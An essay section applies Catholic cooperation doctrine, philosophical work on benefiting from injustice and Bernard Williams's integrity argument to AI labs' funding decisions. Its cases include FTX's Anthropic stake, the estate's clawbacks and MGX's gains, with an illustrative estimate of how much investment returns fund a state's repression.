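Contingent help is easier to justify than necessary help, but it can still be wrong. Nothing in the 1679 case suggests that the master would have given up his plan if his servant had refused. Kaveny infers that the theologians also cared about how working so closely with a wrongdoer affects the helper.

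### When material cooperation is permissible

Almost nobody can avoid cooperating with wrongdoers altogether. Grocers sell food to gluttons, as Grisez observes, and postal workers deliver pornography. The tradition therefore permits material cooperation on four conditions:

1. The helper's act isn't wrong in itself.
2. The helper doesn't intend the wrong, either as an end or as a means.
3. The helper has a good reason, and the reason is proportionate to the gravity of the wrong and to how closely the act contributes to it.
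4. The act doesn't cause scandal, or the helper does enough to counter it.

Most disputes are about the third condition. Flannery's receptionist may be justified in staying at the hospital if his family depends on his wages and he can't find other work. If he could easily work elsewhere, he should leave, although his contribution to the abortions is the same in both cases. The strength of a lab's reason for taking a funder's money likewise depends on what else it could do.

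Grisez complains that Liguori's formula gives little guidance on how to judge whether a reason is proportionate. He would weigh the reason for acting against every reason not to, and the gravity of the wrong and the helper's closeness to it are only some of these. Cooperation can also change the helper's character, her relationship with the wrongdoer and the behaviour of third parties, and it matters whether refusing would prevent the wrong.

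Thomas Aquinas, in the *Summa Theologiae*, defined *scandal* as a word or act that is less than right and gives someone else an occasion to sin. Even an innocent act can qualify if it looks wrong. The Catechism of the Catholic Church defines scandal as an attitude or behaviour that leads another person to do evil, and considers it graver when the person who gives it has authority. A funding deal that other companies copy may therefore be a scandal even if the public ignores it, while public outrage alone does not make a deal one.

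Aquinas also held that when an act could lead people astray because they misunderstand it, one should explain it and, if necessary, postpone it until they understand. Anyone who still uses the act as an excuse after a proper explanation is responsible for that choice. A lab can use this defence only if it is willing to disclose its funding terms and its explanation is true.

### Using the fruits of a past wrong

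The theory of cooperation is about helping with a wrong that someone is committing or will commit. A lab that receives stolen money may have a different problem, since the theft is over and the lab wants to use the proceeds. Kaveny calls this *appropriation* of evil and argues that it needs its own category.

Kaveny's clearest example is a worker who is promoted because her employer unjustly fired the colleague who was next in line. Taking the job doesn't help the employer fire anyone, so concerns about cooperation give her no reason to hesitate, yet most people would feel uneasy in her place. Kaveny says the worker's real question is whether she may build her career on someone else's injustice.

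Kaveny believes earlier theologians overlooked appropriation because they wrote textbooks for priests hearing confessions and concentrated on outward acts and their effects. Someone who uses the fruits of a past wrong may have no visible effect on it. Grisez came close to the idea when he considered whether a gangster's sister may accept her brother's money for college. He thought her problem was similar to cooperation, although taking the money would not help her brother commit crimes.

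Profiting from a wrong is also different from intending it. Kaveny imagines an undertaker who opens an office near Al Capone's headquarters because he predicts many murders. He wants the business, but he has no influence over the killings and so can't intend them. EWTN's *Co-operation In Evil* is stricter and counts a person who directly profits from someone else's immoral operation as intending it. That seems too strict, because a prosecutor's career also depends on crime. But the undertaker would lose his defence if he gained any influence over Capone. Similarly, Kaveny concedes that researchers who use tissue from aborted fetuses normally don't intend the abortions, but might if they signed a contract obliging a clinic to supply a fixed number of fetuses each year.

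The worst form of appropriation is *ratification*, in which someone adopts the wrongdoer's act as his own. Neo-Nazis who used data from the Nazis' experiments on prisoners would be ratifying the experiments, and Kaveny considers this as wrong as formal cooperation. Researchers who detest the Nazis wouldn't be ratifying the experiments, but she still finds their use of the data very hard to justify, because they would be using exactly what the experiments were meant to produce, and partly for the same purpose.

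She gives two reasons for caution even where there is no ratification. One is *seepage*, in which people who benefit from a wrong gradually come to see it more favorably. The other is *self-deception*. While he has no chance to turn Capone in, the undertaker may sincerely believe that he would. Using the fruits of a wrong can also help the wrongdoer excuse it, since he can point to the good that came of it.

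These dangers are smaller for people who have a right to the money. Suppose a mother at home with her children discovers that her husband designs weapons for use against civilians. The family is entitled to his support, so she can think of the money simply as what he owes them. A lab has no such claim on an investor before the deal, so its position is more like the undertaker's.

Kaveny's argument relies on the religious and Aristotelian idea that people's choices shape their characters. A company doesn't quite have a character in that sense, but its staff do, and they can lose the habit of criticising a government whose money pays their salaries. Critics can check for this by comparing what a lab said about a funder before and after the investment.

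Some cases involve both using the proceeds of a wrong and encouraging more of it. If a man steals rare medicine for his sick wife and she takes it, she uses the proceeds of his theft and may also encourage him to steal again. A lab that takes money from a funder who is still stealing is in a similar position, except that it may not know about the theft.

### Vaccines and the duty to object

The Vatican has worked out its view of remote connections most fully for vaccines, some of which manufacturers developed with cell lines descended from aborted fetuses. In 2003 Debra Vinnedge, an American campaigner, asked the Vatican whether parents could have their children vaccinated with them. The Pontifical Academy for Life replied with *Moral Reflections On Vaccines Prepared From Cells Derived From Aborted Human Foetuses* (2005). According to the National Catholic Register's *Vatican Issues Guidelines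 on Use of Abortion-Derived Vaccines*, the Academy allowed Catholics to use the vaccines when there was no alternative and said that they might sometimes be obliged to. The Catholic News Agency (2005) reported that the Academy put the full burden of guilt on the pharmaceutical industry and supported parents who refused the vaccines.

A Vatican instruction of 2008 added that people who use vaccines made with cell lines from aborted fetuses should make their disagreement known and ask for other vaccines. The same passage, which appears in The B.C. Catholic's *No morally relevant cooperation between vaccines and abortion*, distinguishes the people who decide to use these cell lines from those in the same organisation who have no say.

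The *Note on the morality of using some anti-Covid-19 vaccines* (2020), from the Vatican's Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith, applied this reasoning to vaccines developed using cell lines from two abortions in the twentieth century. It classified vaccination as remote, passive material cooperation and held that a grave danger such as the pandemic removed the duty to avoid it. Catholics could therefore take these vaccines when they had no access to ethically irreproachable ones. But the permission "necessarily assumes the opposition to this practice", meaning abortion, by the people who use them. Anyone who refused the vaccines on grounds of conscience had to find other ways to avoid infecting people.

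Cooperation is an odd word for this, since getting vaccinated in 2020 could not have contributed to an abortion decades earlier. Kaveny's category fits better, because the patient uses something that a past wrong made possible.

A lab's executives choose their investors, so they are more like the managers who decide which cell lines to use than like the patient, even if the funder's wrongs are distant, the need is serious and the lab keeps objecting to those wrongs. The lab's junior staff are closer to the patient. The lab also promises its investor a share of future profits, whereas the patient gives nothing to the people who performed the abortions.

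### Advice for Catholic investors

The Vatican has also published investment guidelines for Catholics and Catholic institutions in *Mensuram Bonam* (Beccalli, Camoletto, Dalla Costa and colleagues, 2022). Mifsud (2023), in an article of the same name, notes that the guidelines aren't binding.

The guidelines recommend three strategies. Investors should *engage* with companies to improve their conduct, *enhance* their portfolios by choosing companies that do good, and *exclude* companies that violate the Church's teaching. The guidelines list 24 grounds for concern, including abortion, armaments, human rights violations and totalitarian regimes. Some activities, such as abortion, always require exclusion. A company that does both good and harm may remain eligible if the investor sets limits and presses it to change. Shareholders can do this by voting and talking to managers, and they can sell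 their shares if neither works.

This advice is hard to apply to a company that receives money, because a lab can't vote in a state's affairs or divest from its own shareholder. But a lab can still settle the exclusions before any deal is offered. *Mensuram Bonam* adds that an institution's need to fund its mission must not take priority over the values the mission serves. A lab would violate this principle if it weakened its safety commitments to please an investor.

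### Six questions for a lab

The tests for cooperation and appropriation can be put to the four cases in order, and some of the cases end early.

1. *Does the lab intend the wrong, even as a means?* One check is whether the lab's plan would fail if the funder stopped doing wrong. A state that freed its political prisoners tomorrow could still hold a passive stake, and a rival that stopped racing could still own its shares, so in neither case does the lab intend the wrong. The stake with conditions depends on the contract. If the state pays for general access and doesn't mind how the security services use it, the lab doesn't need them to persecute anyone. If the contract requires a system for tracking dissidents, the lab is in Christine's position and has to refuse. Flannery's broader reading would also condemn a vaguer contract if everyone understood that the services wanted the model for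 tracking dissidents.
2. *Is the lab's own act wrong, apart from any help it gives?* Selling shares isn't wrong in itself, but keeping money that one knows to be stolen is. The Catechism requires people who knowingly benefit from a theft to make restitution, so a lab that knows can't plead the value of its research.
3. *How close is the help?* A passive stake is mediate, remote and contingent. Access for the security services is mediate but proximate. The rival's case is in between, because the returns go back into the same business that is doing the racing.
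4. *Is the reason proportionate?* A fairly modest reason is enough for the passive stake, but the lab needs to have looked for other investors. Giving model access to services that will probably use it to hunt dissidents requires a reason as serious as the persecution, and faster growth isn't one. With the rival's money, the reason and the wrong are both about the danger from AI. The deal is justified only if the lab can reasonably expect to reduce that danger by more than the rival's returns increase it.
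5. *Is the lab using the fruits of a wrong?* If a state earned its money honestly, the passive stake is a matter of cooperation alone. If Wenar is right that unaccountable rulers are selling their people's oil, it is also appropriation. The risk of seepage is greatest with the rival, because the lab would use profits from the AI race to build more AI.
6. *Will others follow the lab into wrongdoing?* A lab with a passive investor can publish the terms and go on criticising the state, as the vaccine statements require of patients. It can't explain a secret agreement, and publishing the conditions of the second case might only show other companies what they could sell.

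### Can the categories excuse anything?

Someone who wants to justify a deal can usually describe it as remote and the reason for it as grave. Even Vatican bodies have classified the same act differently. In 2017 the Pontifical Academy for Life concluded that using vaccines derived from aborted fetuses involved no morally relevant cooperation with abortion, but in 2020 the Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith called it remote cooperation. *Cooperation with Evil Reconsidered* observes that liberal and conservative Christians disagree about which issues deserve attention and when cooperation becomes a problem. In *Never-Ending Story of the Use of Vaccines Derived from Aborted Infants*, Balák (2017) complains that consequentialist reasoning dominates the moral assessment of these vaccines.

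The categories can be just as unhelpful to someone who wants to condemn an action. The theologian Russell Smith classified research on tissue from aborted fetuses as one of the less serious kinds of cooperation but still concluded that it was impermissible. Kaveny shows that his reasons had little to do with the classification. He objected to treating the fetuses as instruments of medical progress and thought researchers could meet their needs in other ways.

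Still, no reason justifies formal cooperation, and the 1679 condemnation held that the threat of dismissal didn't justify carrying the ladder. The permission to use a tainted vaccine lapses when a patient can get an untainted one. A lab that uses this reasoning to justify taking tainted money must accept the same limit, and its justification fails if untainted investors were willing to fund it.

The test has a more serious weakness when a company applies it to itself. The textbooks were written for confessors, who judged other people's conduct and had no stake in the verdict. Executives who judge their own reason for accepting a deal can gain a lot by approving it, which is another argument for letting outsiders review it.

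The test can also miss harms that build up from many small contributions. Farrell reports that the ethicist Albino Barrera finds the principle of cooperation inadequate for such harms in markets and draws on Kutz to supplement it. According to Cahill, Coleman and Fullam, Kaveny herself later argued that the category was insufficient for questions such as whether to shop at a store that sells some sweatshop goods. A passive stake raises the same problem. One company's shares add almost nothing to a state's income, but all the state's investments together may pay for its police.

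Demanding that everyone cut every tie also has drawbacks. Kaveny (2007) considered whether Catholics who oppose abortion could keep donating to Amnesty International despite its position on the issue. She thought the donations were probably justified under the traditional test, though some people may be called to bear "prophetic witness" by refusing any connection at all. She asked who would defend refugees and victims of torture if everyone did that. Similarly, a lab can reasonably say that someone has to do safety research. But if it asks the public to trust it because its principles are stricter than its competitors', the public can fairly expect it to refuse some money that the traditional test would allow.

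### Reading intentions

The French philosopher Blaise Pascal attacked the reliance on intention in his *Provincial Letters*, more than twenty years before Innocent's condemnation. He mocked Jesuit writers who allowed servants to carry love letters and hold ladders, provided that they directed their intention to their wages and not to their masters' sins. Any accomplice can direct his intention this way, and nobody else can check whether he has. In Grisez's example of the police officers, a bystander would see no difference between George and Jane.

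One reply is that private thoughts can't cancel the public meaning of an act. Thomistica's *Some Simple Mistakes about Formal Cooperation* (2012) argues that a guest who shakes someone's hand at a party can't then claim to have remained privately indifferent. Flannery's interpretation of Liguori has a similar advantage, because outsiders can often see whether an act has any point apart from the wrongdoer's plan. For a company, the evidence includes contracts and staff bonuses. If the bonuses depend on how many dissidents the system finds, the managers' stated intentions hardly matter.

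The evidence will usually be less clear than that, but a lab gains less from the uncertainty than Pascal's servants did. Even if it persuades everyone that it wanted only the money, it has shown only that its cooperation was material, and it still needs a reason proportionate to the wrong.

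## Wrongs of acceptance that need no contribution: benefit, taint and integrity

Most people think a woman who inherits a painting shouldn't keep it once she learns it was stolen, even though she neither helped with the theft nor intended it. Theories about accomplices can't explain this, because she wasn't an accomplice. Kaveny's idea of appropriation was one attempt to explain it. Secular philosophers have come to the same problem mainly through arguments about slavery, colonialism and climate change, where the wrongdoers are often dead but people who benefited are still alive.

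### What an innocent beneficiary owes

In *On Benefiting from Injustice* (2007), the political philosopher Daniel Butt imagines four farmers on an island, each of whom needs 200 kilos of a root crop a year to live. Farmer A works from dawn to dusk and grows 700 kilos. The others work five hours a day and grow 200 each. Then D secretly diverts an underground river to boost her own crop, but botches the job. She and C harvest nothing, while B, to her surprise, harvests 400 kilos. D kills herself, and C will die unless someone gives her 200 kilos.

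Butt thinks that B has the duty to help C, even though A could help most easily. Neither A nor B did anything wrong, but B is better off because of the act that ruined C.

C's case is easy in one respect, because she is starving and somebody ought to feed her. Butt argues that beneficiaries can owe compensation even to victims who aren't in need. He says people who condemn an injustice should want its effects undone. In his view, someone who condemns it but won't give up what it brought her isn't taking her own judgement seriously, and her refusal "undermines the condemnation."

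The duty normally arises only if the wrongdoer can't or won't pay, and it never exceeds the benefit. Butt explains the second limit with an example from a critic, Robert Fullinwider. While you are on holiday, your neighbour leaves instructions for builders to pave his driveway, but his enemy swaps them and the builders pave yours instead. Fullinwider thinks that paying your neighbour would be generous but not obligatory. Butt replies that it depends on what the driveway is worth to you. If the work cost £500 but you would have paid only £200 for it, you owe at most £200, which leaves you no worse off than if the enemy had done nothing.

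Goodin and Barry, in *Benefiting from the Wrong-doing of Others* (2014), ask what you should do if you learn at 50 that your father bribed an official to get you into Harvard. You can't give the education back. They think you should give up its cash value and use the money to compensate the applicant who lost the place. They also think you should take reasonable steps to find out whether you have benefited from a wrong. If you think there is a 30% chance that a $100,000 benefit came from a bribe, one solution is to give up $30,000.

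Goodin and Barry also distinguish giving up the benefit from compensating the victim. Suppose ten students were admitted through bribes but only one deserving applicant lost a place. One student's payment might cover that applicant's whole loss. Goodin and Barry hold that all ten should still give up what they gained, and that the surplus could go towards preventing bribery.

### Is benefiting enough?

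A terrorist's bomb drives two strangers into the same café, where they meet and later start a profitable business. They would never have met without the bombing, but it seems far-fetched that they owe its victims a share of the profits. Barry and Wiens, in *Benefiting from Wrongdoing and Sustaining Wrongful Harm*, use this case to argue that benefiting from a wrong creates a duty only if keeping the benefit sustains the harm. The business partners aren't keeping anything from the victims of the bomb. But if Bill steals John's car and gives it to Susan, she sustains the harm for as long as she keeps it, because John still has no car.

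The idea covers more than the stolen object. Suppose Bill keeps the car he stole from John and gives Susan his own old one. John still has a claim on what Susan received, up to the value of his car, because the theft increased Bill's wealth by that amount and his gift to her came out of his total wealth. Lawyers call this *tracing*.

Some sceptics think that restitution of this kind explains every case in which a beneficiary owes something. Barry and Wiens count Norbert Anwander among them. His *Contributing and Benefiting* (2005) responds to Thomas Pogge's claim that people in rich countries have a strict duty not to profit from the unjust impoverishment of others. Barry and Wiens find the restitution account too narrow. If a law firm systematically holds women back, the men it promotes may not have taken a post from any particular woman, but they still seem to owe the women something. In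 *The Normative Implications of Benefiting from Injustice* (2014), Haydar and Øverland find a strong duty to give up benefits only where some further factor is present. Butt himself acknowledges, in *A Doctrine Quite New and Altogether Untenable*, that defenders of the duty must both specify which benefits trigger it and persuade people who don't feel its force.

The bombing case shows that causation alone is too weak a link. But the objection does little to excuse someone who holds stolen money, since that is the clearest example of keeping what another person has a claim to. It matters more for a repressive state's investments. If nobody can trace the money to a wrong against particular people, the lab that receives it may owe the state's victims nothing as a beneficiary, however badly the state behaves.

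### Choosing to benefit

Unlike the farmer with the surprise harvest, who couldn't have avoided her gain, a lab negotiates its funding for weeks and then signs for it. Avia Pasternak argues that it makes a large difference whether the recipient could have avoided the benefit, in a 2014 article that Unterreiner summarises in *The Paradox of the Benefiting Samaritan* (2019). Her example is a company that knowingly buys from a factory whose bosses violate the workers' rights. If the factory can't pay full compensation, she thinks the company may owe the workers more than it gained, because accepting the benefit was itself a wrong against them. In a later paper, *Intending to Benefit from Wrongdoing*, Goodin and Pasternak argue that even people who can't avoid a benefit can do wrong by forming certain intentions to profit from it.

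Unterreiner thinks that Pasternak's principle condemns too many people. An anti-smoking campaigner earns his salary because tobacco companies make people ill, and a newspaper may gain readers by exposing an unjust president. Both could have chosen other work, but nobody thinks they should be penalized. Unterreiner argues that the wrong is seeking the fruits of injustice mainly to enrich oneself. If the campaigner's diary showed that he cheered each rise in teenage cancer deaths because it would pay for his holidays, we would judge him differently even if his public work were the same.

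A lab that criticises its funder's conduct is only weakly comparable to the honest campaigner, because his donors oppose smoking, while the lab's money comes from the government it criticises. Unterreiner discusses a closer case, in which a lawyer gets hold of a dead mob boss's fortune. It would be wrong for the lawyer to spend it on vintage cars, but not to give it to an anti-corruption charity. Unterreiner finds it hard to say what we should think if the lawyer started a business with it that created well-paid jobs. A lab is in much the same position, since the money that pays for its safety research also makes its owners rich.

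### What happened to the FTX customers' money

FTX told its customers that they still owned their deposits. Gary Wang, a co-founder who pleaded guilty, testified that FTX's software let its sister trading firm, Alameda, run a negative balance and draw on a $65 billion line of credit that no other customer had. Alameda could therefore spend customers' deposits while their accounts still showed their full balances.

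Bankman-Fried invested $500 million in Anthropic in late 2021 for a 13.5% stake, according to *Sam Bankman-Fried's former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall* (Grigera Naón, 2026), which relies on *New York Times* reporting. Later funding rounds diluted the stake, which is why most accounts put it at about 8%. In November 2022 a run on his exchange, FTX, exposed an $8 billion shortfall in customers' accounts.

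The bankruptcy estate sold the shares in 2024 for about $1.3 billion, roughly $800 million more than FTX had paid. EconoTimes' *FTX Estate’s Anthropic Sale Returned $1.3 Billion; Stake Would Be $117.6 Billion* (2026) calculates the larger figure by applying FTX's 2024 percentage to a valuation of $1.5 trillion, without allowing for later dilution. Bankman-Fried has criticised the administrators for selling, but customers were waiting for their money, and holding the shares would have put it at risk again.

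In October 2024, a court approved FTX's repayment plan, which promised about 98% of creditors nearly a fifth more than the dollar value of their claims on the day FTX went bankrupt. FTX (2026) announced a fifth distribution, of about $900 million, for 31 July. But Bitcoin's price had more than tripled between the bankruptcy and the plan's approval, so a customer who had owned one bitcoin got back enough to buy about a third of one. Butt compares victims' situation with what it would have been if the wrong had never happened. By that standard, many FTX customers are still worse off, although they have received more dollars than they were owed in 2022.

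The trial judge, Lewis Kaplan, gave Bankman-Fried no credit for the recovery, saying that a thief who wins in Las Vegas with stolen money doesn't earn a lighter sentence by repaying his victims from the winnings. An appeals court has upheld a separate order that Bankman-Fried forfeit $11.02 billion. According to EconoTimes' *Bankman-Fried’s $11.02 Billion Forfeiture Stands Apart From FTX Payouts* (2026), he asked the Supreme Court in September to review the case, arguing that he had surrendered assets to repay customers.

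The estate also pursued recipients of money from FTX and its executives. In February 2023 its new managers wrote to politicians and political committees, asking them to return donations by the end of the month and reserving the right to sue. The Metropolitan Museum of Art agreed to return $550,000, and Stanford University said it would return everything it had received. Effective Ventures, a group of charities in the effective altruism movement, which tries to use evidence to do the most good, settled for about $27 million. The Alignment Research Center, a small nonprofit that studies AI safety, said it would return a $1.25 million grant because the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors, whether or not the law required repayment.

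### What Anthropic owed before and after the collapse

Anthropic kept the $500 million that FTX had invested, and the estate sold the shares that FTX had bought with it. The charities had received gifts, so FTX had received nothing in return for the customers' money it gave them. American bankruptcy law makes a similar distinction. It lets an estate recover money that a fraudster gave away, but it protects recipients who acted in good faith, to the extent that they gave value in return.

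Before FTX collapsed, Anthropic's duty was to make reasonable checks, which probably would not have exposed the fraud. Temasek, Singapore's state investment company, examined FTX for about eight months before investing, and later wrote off its entire $275 million investment. Anthropic was selling its own shares to FTX, so it had less reason than Temasek to ask for FTX's accounts and less power to get them. Grigera Naón reports that Bankman-Fried and Amodei moved in the same circles and shared a concern about AI, and people tend to ask fewer questions of a funder who shares their beliefs. This isn't evidence that Anthropic knew about the fraud, but it is a reason to take more care with the next friendly funder.

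Anthropic's obligations after November 2022 depend on which theory is right. On Barry and Wiens's view, Anthropic owed little if it had sold the shares at a fair price. The customers' $500 million had turned into shares, which passed to the estate, so Anthropic was no longer withholding anything from anyone. Butt would also count any further advantage Anthropic gained, such as having raised more money in 2022 than other investors would have supplied. But he would have Anthropic pay only if customers still had losses to recover, which brings back the question of whether to measure those losses in dollars or bitcoin.

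Goodin and Barry's view is more demanding, because a beneficiary should give up wrongful gains even after the victims have their money back. But they allow an excuse when the gain is so entangled with the beneficiary's own efforts that nobody could separate the two without serious damage. Four years of work by Anthropic's staff are now mixed up with whatever FTX's investment made possible. Any beneficiary could make this excuse, so it deserves some suspicion, but here it seems largely true.

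Some reports said that Anthropic's founders could reject buyers when the shares were sold. If so, each bidder they turned away might have lowered the price, and FTX's customers would have received less money. Excluding Saudi Arabia may have been right on security grounds, but it still shows that refusing one funder's money can come at the expense of another funder's victims.

### Moral taint

During the campaign against apartheid, students demanded that American universities sell their shares in companies that did business in South Africa. One university's sale would hardly have affected the South African government, since another investor would have bought the shares. In *Racism and Moral Pollution* (1986), the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah considered whether an investor could have a reason to sell anyway. He discussed *moral taint*, the idea that a connection with other people's wrongdoing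 can damage someone's integrity without making them responsible for the wrong.

In *Complicity and Moral Accountability*, Gregory Mellema similarly distinguishes being tainted by what someone else did from being responsible for its outcome. He holds that a person is an accomplice only if they perform an action that contributes to the wrong, and that performing such an action is always blameworthy.

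Taint is a vague idea, but it may call for a response even if it brings neither blame nor a debt. A man who discovers that a slave trader built his family's house isn't guilty of anything, but we would think less of him if he didn't care. He might tell visitors who built the house, or support a memorial. For a lab, the equivalent would be to name the funder publicly and say plainly what it thinks of the funder's conduct.

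Philosophers disagree about how taint spreads. Unterreiner reports Tom Parr's view that a benefit is tainted when the wrongdoer intended the recipient to have it, because keeping it completes the wrongdoer's plan. On that view, Anthropic had an extra reason to give up FTX's money, since Bankman-Fried chose to send it there. Goodin and Barry had rejected this idea two years before Parr's article, arguing that one person's guilty intentions don't pass to another along with the benefit. Unterreiner adds that, by Parr's test, a thief who intercepts a mobster's legacy doesn't hold a tainted benefit, because the mobster never meant him to have it. These are good objections to treating intention as the whole explanation of taint. But without some such limit, everyone is tainted, as Shaw thought, and taint can't help a lab choose between investors.

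### George and the weapons laboratory

Bernard Williams's essay *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973) gives the best-known argument that a person may refuse to take part in something even when refusing makes the outcome worse. In one of its examples, George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. Poor health limits the jobs he can do, and his wife has to work to support them, which is hard on their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he can't accept because he opposes such weapons. The older chemist answers that the work will continue without him, and that the job would otherwise go to someone with no scruples who would push the research along faster. George's wife sees nothing especially wrong with the work.

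A utilitarian, who judges acts by their effects on everyone's welfare, must say that George should take the job, because his family would be better off and the weapons would arrive later. Williams objects partly because utilitarians must find this answer *obvious*. They treat George's opposition as one more feeling in the sum, alongside his wife's worries and the other candidate's enthusiasm. But it is one of the convictions George has built his life around. Williams argues that each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves. In his view, a theory that requires George to drop his convictions whenever other people's plans change the sum attacks his integrity in the literal sense, by separating what he does from what he believes.

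The older chemist's argument is familiar in AI. Someone who fears powerful AI but founds a company to build it, so that less careful people don't get there first, has in effect taken George's job. Such a founder can't easily cite George when refusing an investor. The founder has accepted that a keener rival is a reason to build the technology, and so must explain why a keener rival isn't also a reason to take the money.

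One explanation is that accepting one hard compromise doesn't commit anyone to accepting every later one. If George took the job to slow the research, he could still refuse to test the weapons on prisoners. His integrity would then depend on the limits he set at the start and whether he kept to them.

### Can a company have integrity?

Williams was writing about a person with a single life and deep convictions. A company has no convictions apart from those of the people who run it, and those people come and go. It can't feel torn the way George does. If integrity means being true to oneself, it requires a self, and it is doubtful that a company has one.

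A company can make commitments that other people rely on, though. Engineers may turn down better-paid jobs to work at a lab because of its safety mission, and legislators may trust its advice for the same reason. An organisation can therefore have a more limited kind of integrity, which is to act on the reasons it gave people for trusting it. If it doesn't, it wrongs those people, whatever the effect on the funder's victims.

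Whether a lab betrays its safety mission by accepting funding depends on what it promised. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company whose charter commits it to a public purpose as well as profit. Its stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. That purpose doesn't mention investors, and a lab could pursue it as sincerely with money from Qatar as with money from California. Gulf investment is harder to reconcile with Amodei's public argument that democracies should set the terms for powerful AI, and with the company's reported past decision to refuse such investment.

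People can change a policy without losing their integrity, but they should say so and explain why. Amodei did this for Anthropic's staff in his memo, but the public learned his reasons through the press. Anthropic later named QIA as an investor, but that doesn't explain why an earlier objection no longer applies.

### Whose hands are clean?

An obvious objection to George's refusal is that he is thinking about himself. He keeps a clear conscience, but his children have less and the weapons are developed sooner. Critics could object in much the same way to a lab that refused a state's money, because the lab would avoid taint while the state invested in a less careful competitor. Judge Lindsey kept his promise not to touch Rockefeller's money, so the children's association did not receive it.

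Williams answered this charge in *Utilitarianism and Moral Self-Indulgence* (1976). He agreed that there is something wrong with a person who refuses mainly to admire his own purity. But George may be thinking about what nerve gas does to people, and not about his integrity at all. We can then still call him a man of integrity, but integrity isn't his reason for refusing. The objection assumes that anyone who refuses to do something terrible must care more about himself than about what he is refusing to do.

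This is a good defence of George's motives, but it doesn't show that he is right to refuse. Someone can refuse for admirable reasons, and the refusal can still do too much harm to others. Williams didn't claim that integrity should always take priority, and it would be hard to defend George if his refusal led directly to thousands of deaths.

The defence is also harder for a company to use, because a reputation for principle is worth money. A lab that publicly turns down an investor may care about the investor's victims or about its customers' good opinion. A refusal that left the lab worse off and that it didn't advertise would be better evidence of principle.

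The clean-hands reply also overlooks the victims. A customer who lost her savings may object to someone else enjoying them because she wants her money back, not because she cares about anyone's purity. When the people the money was taken from object to its acceptance, calling the objection self-regarding doesn't answer their complaint.

### Debts and commitments in the four cases

A lab that sells a passive stake to a state probably owes the state's victims nothing as a beneficiary, unless someone can trace the money to a wrong such as forced labour. If Wenar is right about oil, the state's citizens have a claim on the money itself. The shares would then belong to them too, as FTX's shares belonged in fairness to its customers, but there is no administrator to take the shares from the rulers and sell them on the citizens' behalf. Whether the deal damages the lab's integrity depends on the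 lab's record. A lab that has publicly ruled out such money has more to explain than one that never discussed it.

The stake with conditions is bad mainly because of what the security services might do with the models. If they never use the models, the lab contributes nothing to repression, but it has still agreed to serve an agency whose work it says it abhors. Views based on contribution cannot easily explain what is wrong with that agreement. Williams's view easily can, because the lab was willing to act against its convictions for money.

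If a lab innocently accepts stolen money, its duties begin when it discovers the theft, and the shares it gave in exchange may discharge most of them. A lab that suspected theft is in a much worse position. Barry and Wiens point out that people with suspicions about a gift can't later plead that they made plans around it, so such a lab couldn't keep the money on the grounds that it had already bought chips. It also shouldn't be able to settle the debt with worthless shares. The money's owners never chose to invest, so they should be free to take either the shares or their money back.

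The rival's money involves no theft and, so far, perhaps no identifiable victims, so theories of benefit hardly apply to it. Integrity matters more here than in the other cases, because the lab would be funded partly by the profits of a race it calls reckless. The lab can answer, as the older chemist did, that the race will go on regardless and that it is better to have a careful competitor in it. But that argument gave George a reason to take the job only if he would do it with less zeal than the other candidate, so it doesn't excuse a lab that takes a rival's money and then races just as hard.

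## What the funder gets from the lab: returns, technology and influence

How much a lab contributes to its funder's wrongs depends on what the funder gets for its money, which could be profit, technology or influence over the lab. Funders may also gain respectability, but that matters mainly through its effect on how other people behave.

### MGX's $20 billion gain

Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on their first day of trading, up from the offer price of $83. Varghese reports that MGX had an unrealised gain of about $20 billion at that closing price, a figure a spokesperson gave to Bloomberg. The unrealised gain is the market value of the shares MGX still holds, minus what it paid for them.

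The gain alone isn't enough to work out how much MGX invested. It could have come from about $6 billion invested at the February 2026 valuation of $380 billion, or about $26 billion invested at the May valuation of $965 billion. Both figures ignore the new shares Anthropic has issued since. On these assumptions, $4 billion to $7 billion of the gain came from the first day's rise above the offer price, and a fall in the share price could erase that within a week.

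Some of the profit may not belong to Abu Dhabi. MGX has closed a fund with $49 billion in commitments. If that fund holds any of the Anthropic shares, its investors are entitled to part of the gain.

### How much of the gain pays for wrongdoing

MGX's gain overstates what Anthropic did for Abu Dhabi, because MGX would probably have made something on another investment. A state also spends only part of any extra income on repression. A simple estimate allows for both:

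extra money for wrongdoing = (gain on the stake − gain on the next-best investment) × share of marginal income spent on the wrong

*Marginal income* here is the income the state has because of the deal and would not otherwise have had.

In the passive-stake case, suppose the lab doubles in value, so the fund gains $1 billion on its $1 billion stake. Suppose also that the fund's next-best investment would have gained $0.1 billion, and that the state spends 2% of any extra income on repression. The deal then increases the state's spending on repression by $18 million, which is ($1 billion − $0.1 billion) × 0.02. All three inputs are invented for illustration, and the result depends heavily on each.

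| Assumption | Gain on the stake | Gain on the next-best investment | Share spent on the wrong | Extra money for the wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | $1 billion | $0.1 billion | 2% | $18 million |
| Next-best investment does almost as well | $1 billion | $0.8 billion | 2% | $4 million |
| State spends more of its extra income on repression | $1 billion | $0.1 billion | 10% | $90 million |
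| Next-best investment does better | $1 billion | $1.5 billion | 2% | −$10 million |
| Lab loses half its value | −$0.5 billion | $0.1 billion | 2% | −$12 million |

A negative result means that the state has less to spend on repression than if the lab had refused its money.

Gardner would object to subtracting the gain on the next-best investment, because he thinks people are responsible for their own contributions even when others would have made the same ones. On his view, the lab contributes $20 million both in the starting example and when the next-best investment does almost as well, although the estimate falls to $4 million in the second case.

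When the deal is signed, nobody knows that the lab will double in value. If the fund pays what the shares are worth, it can expect roughly the return it would get on equally risky investments elsewhere. A gain as large as MGX's would then be due to luck or good judgement, not to any special benefit from the lab.

This reasoning fails if the lab sells its shares too cheaply, as can easily happen in a private round. In April 2026 Amazon invested $5 billion at a valuation of $350 billion, although other investors had offered to buy at more than $800 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon to Invest an Additional $5 Billion in Anthropic* (2026). On those figures, Amazon paid less than half of what others might have paid. Amazon also supplies computing, which may explain the discount. Public offerings can be underpriced too. Anthropic's shares closed 17% above the offering price on their first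 day, and MGX was one of the buyers in the offering. A lab uneasy about a funder can at least refuse to give it a discount.

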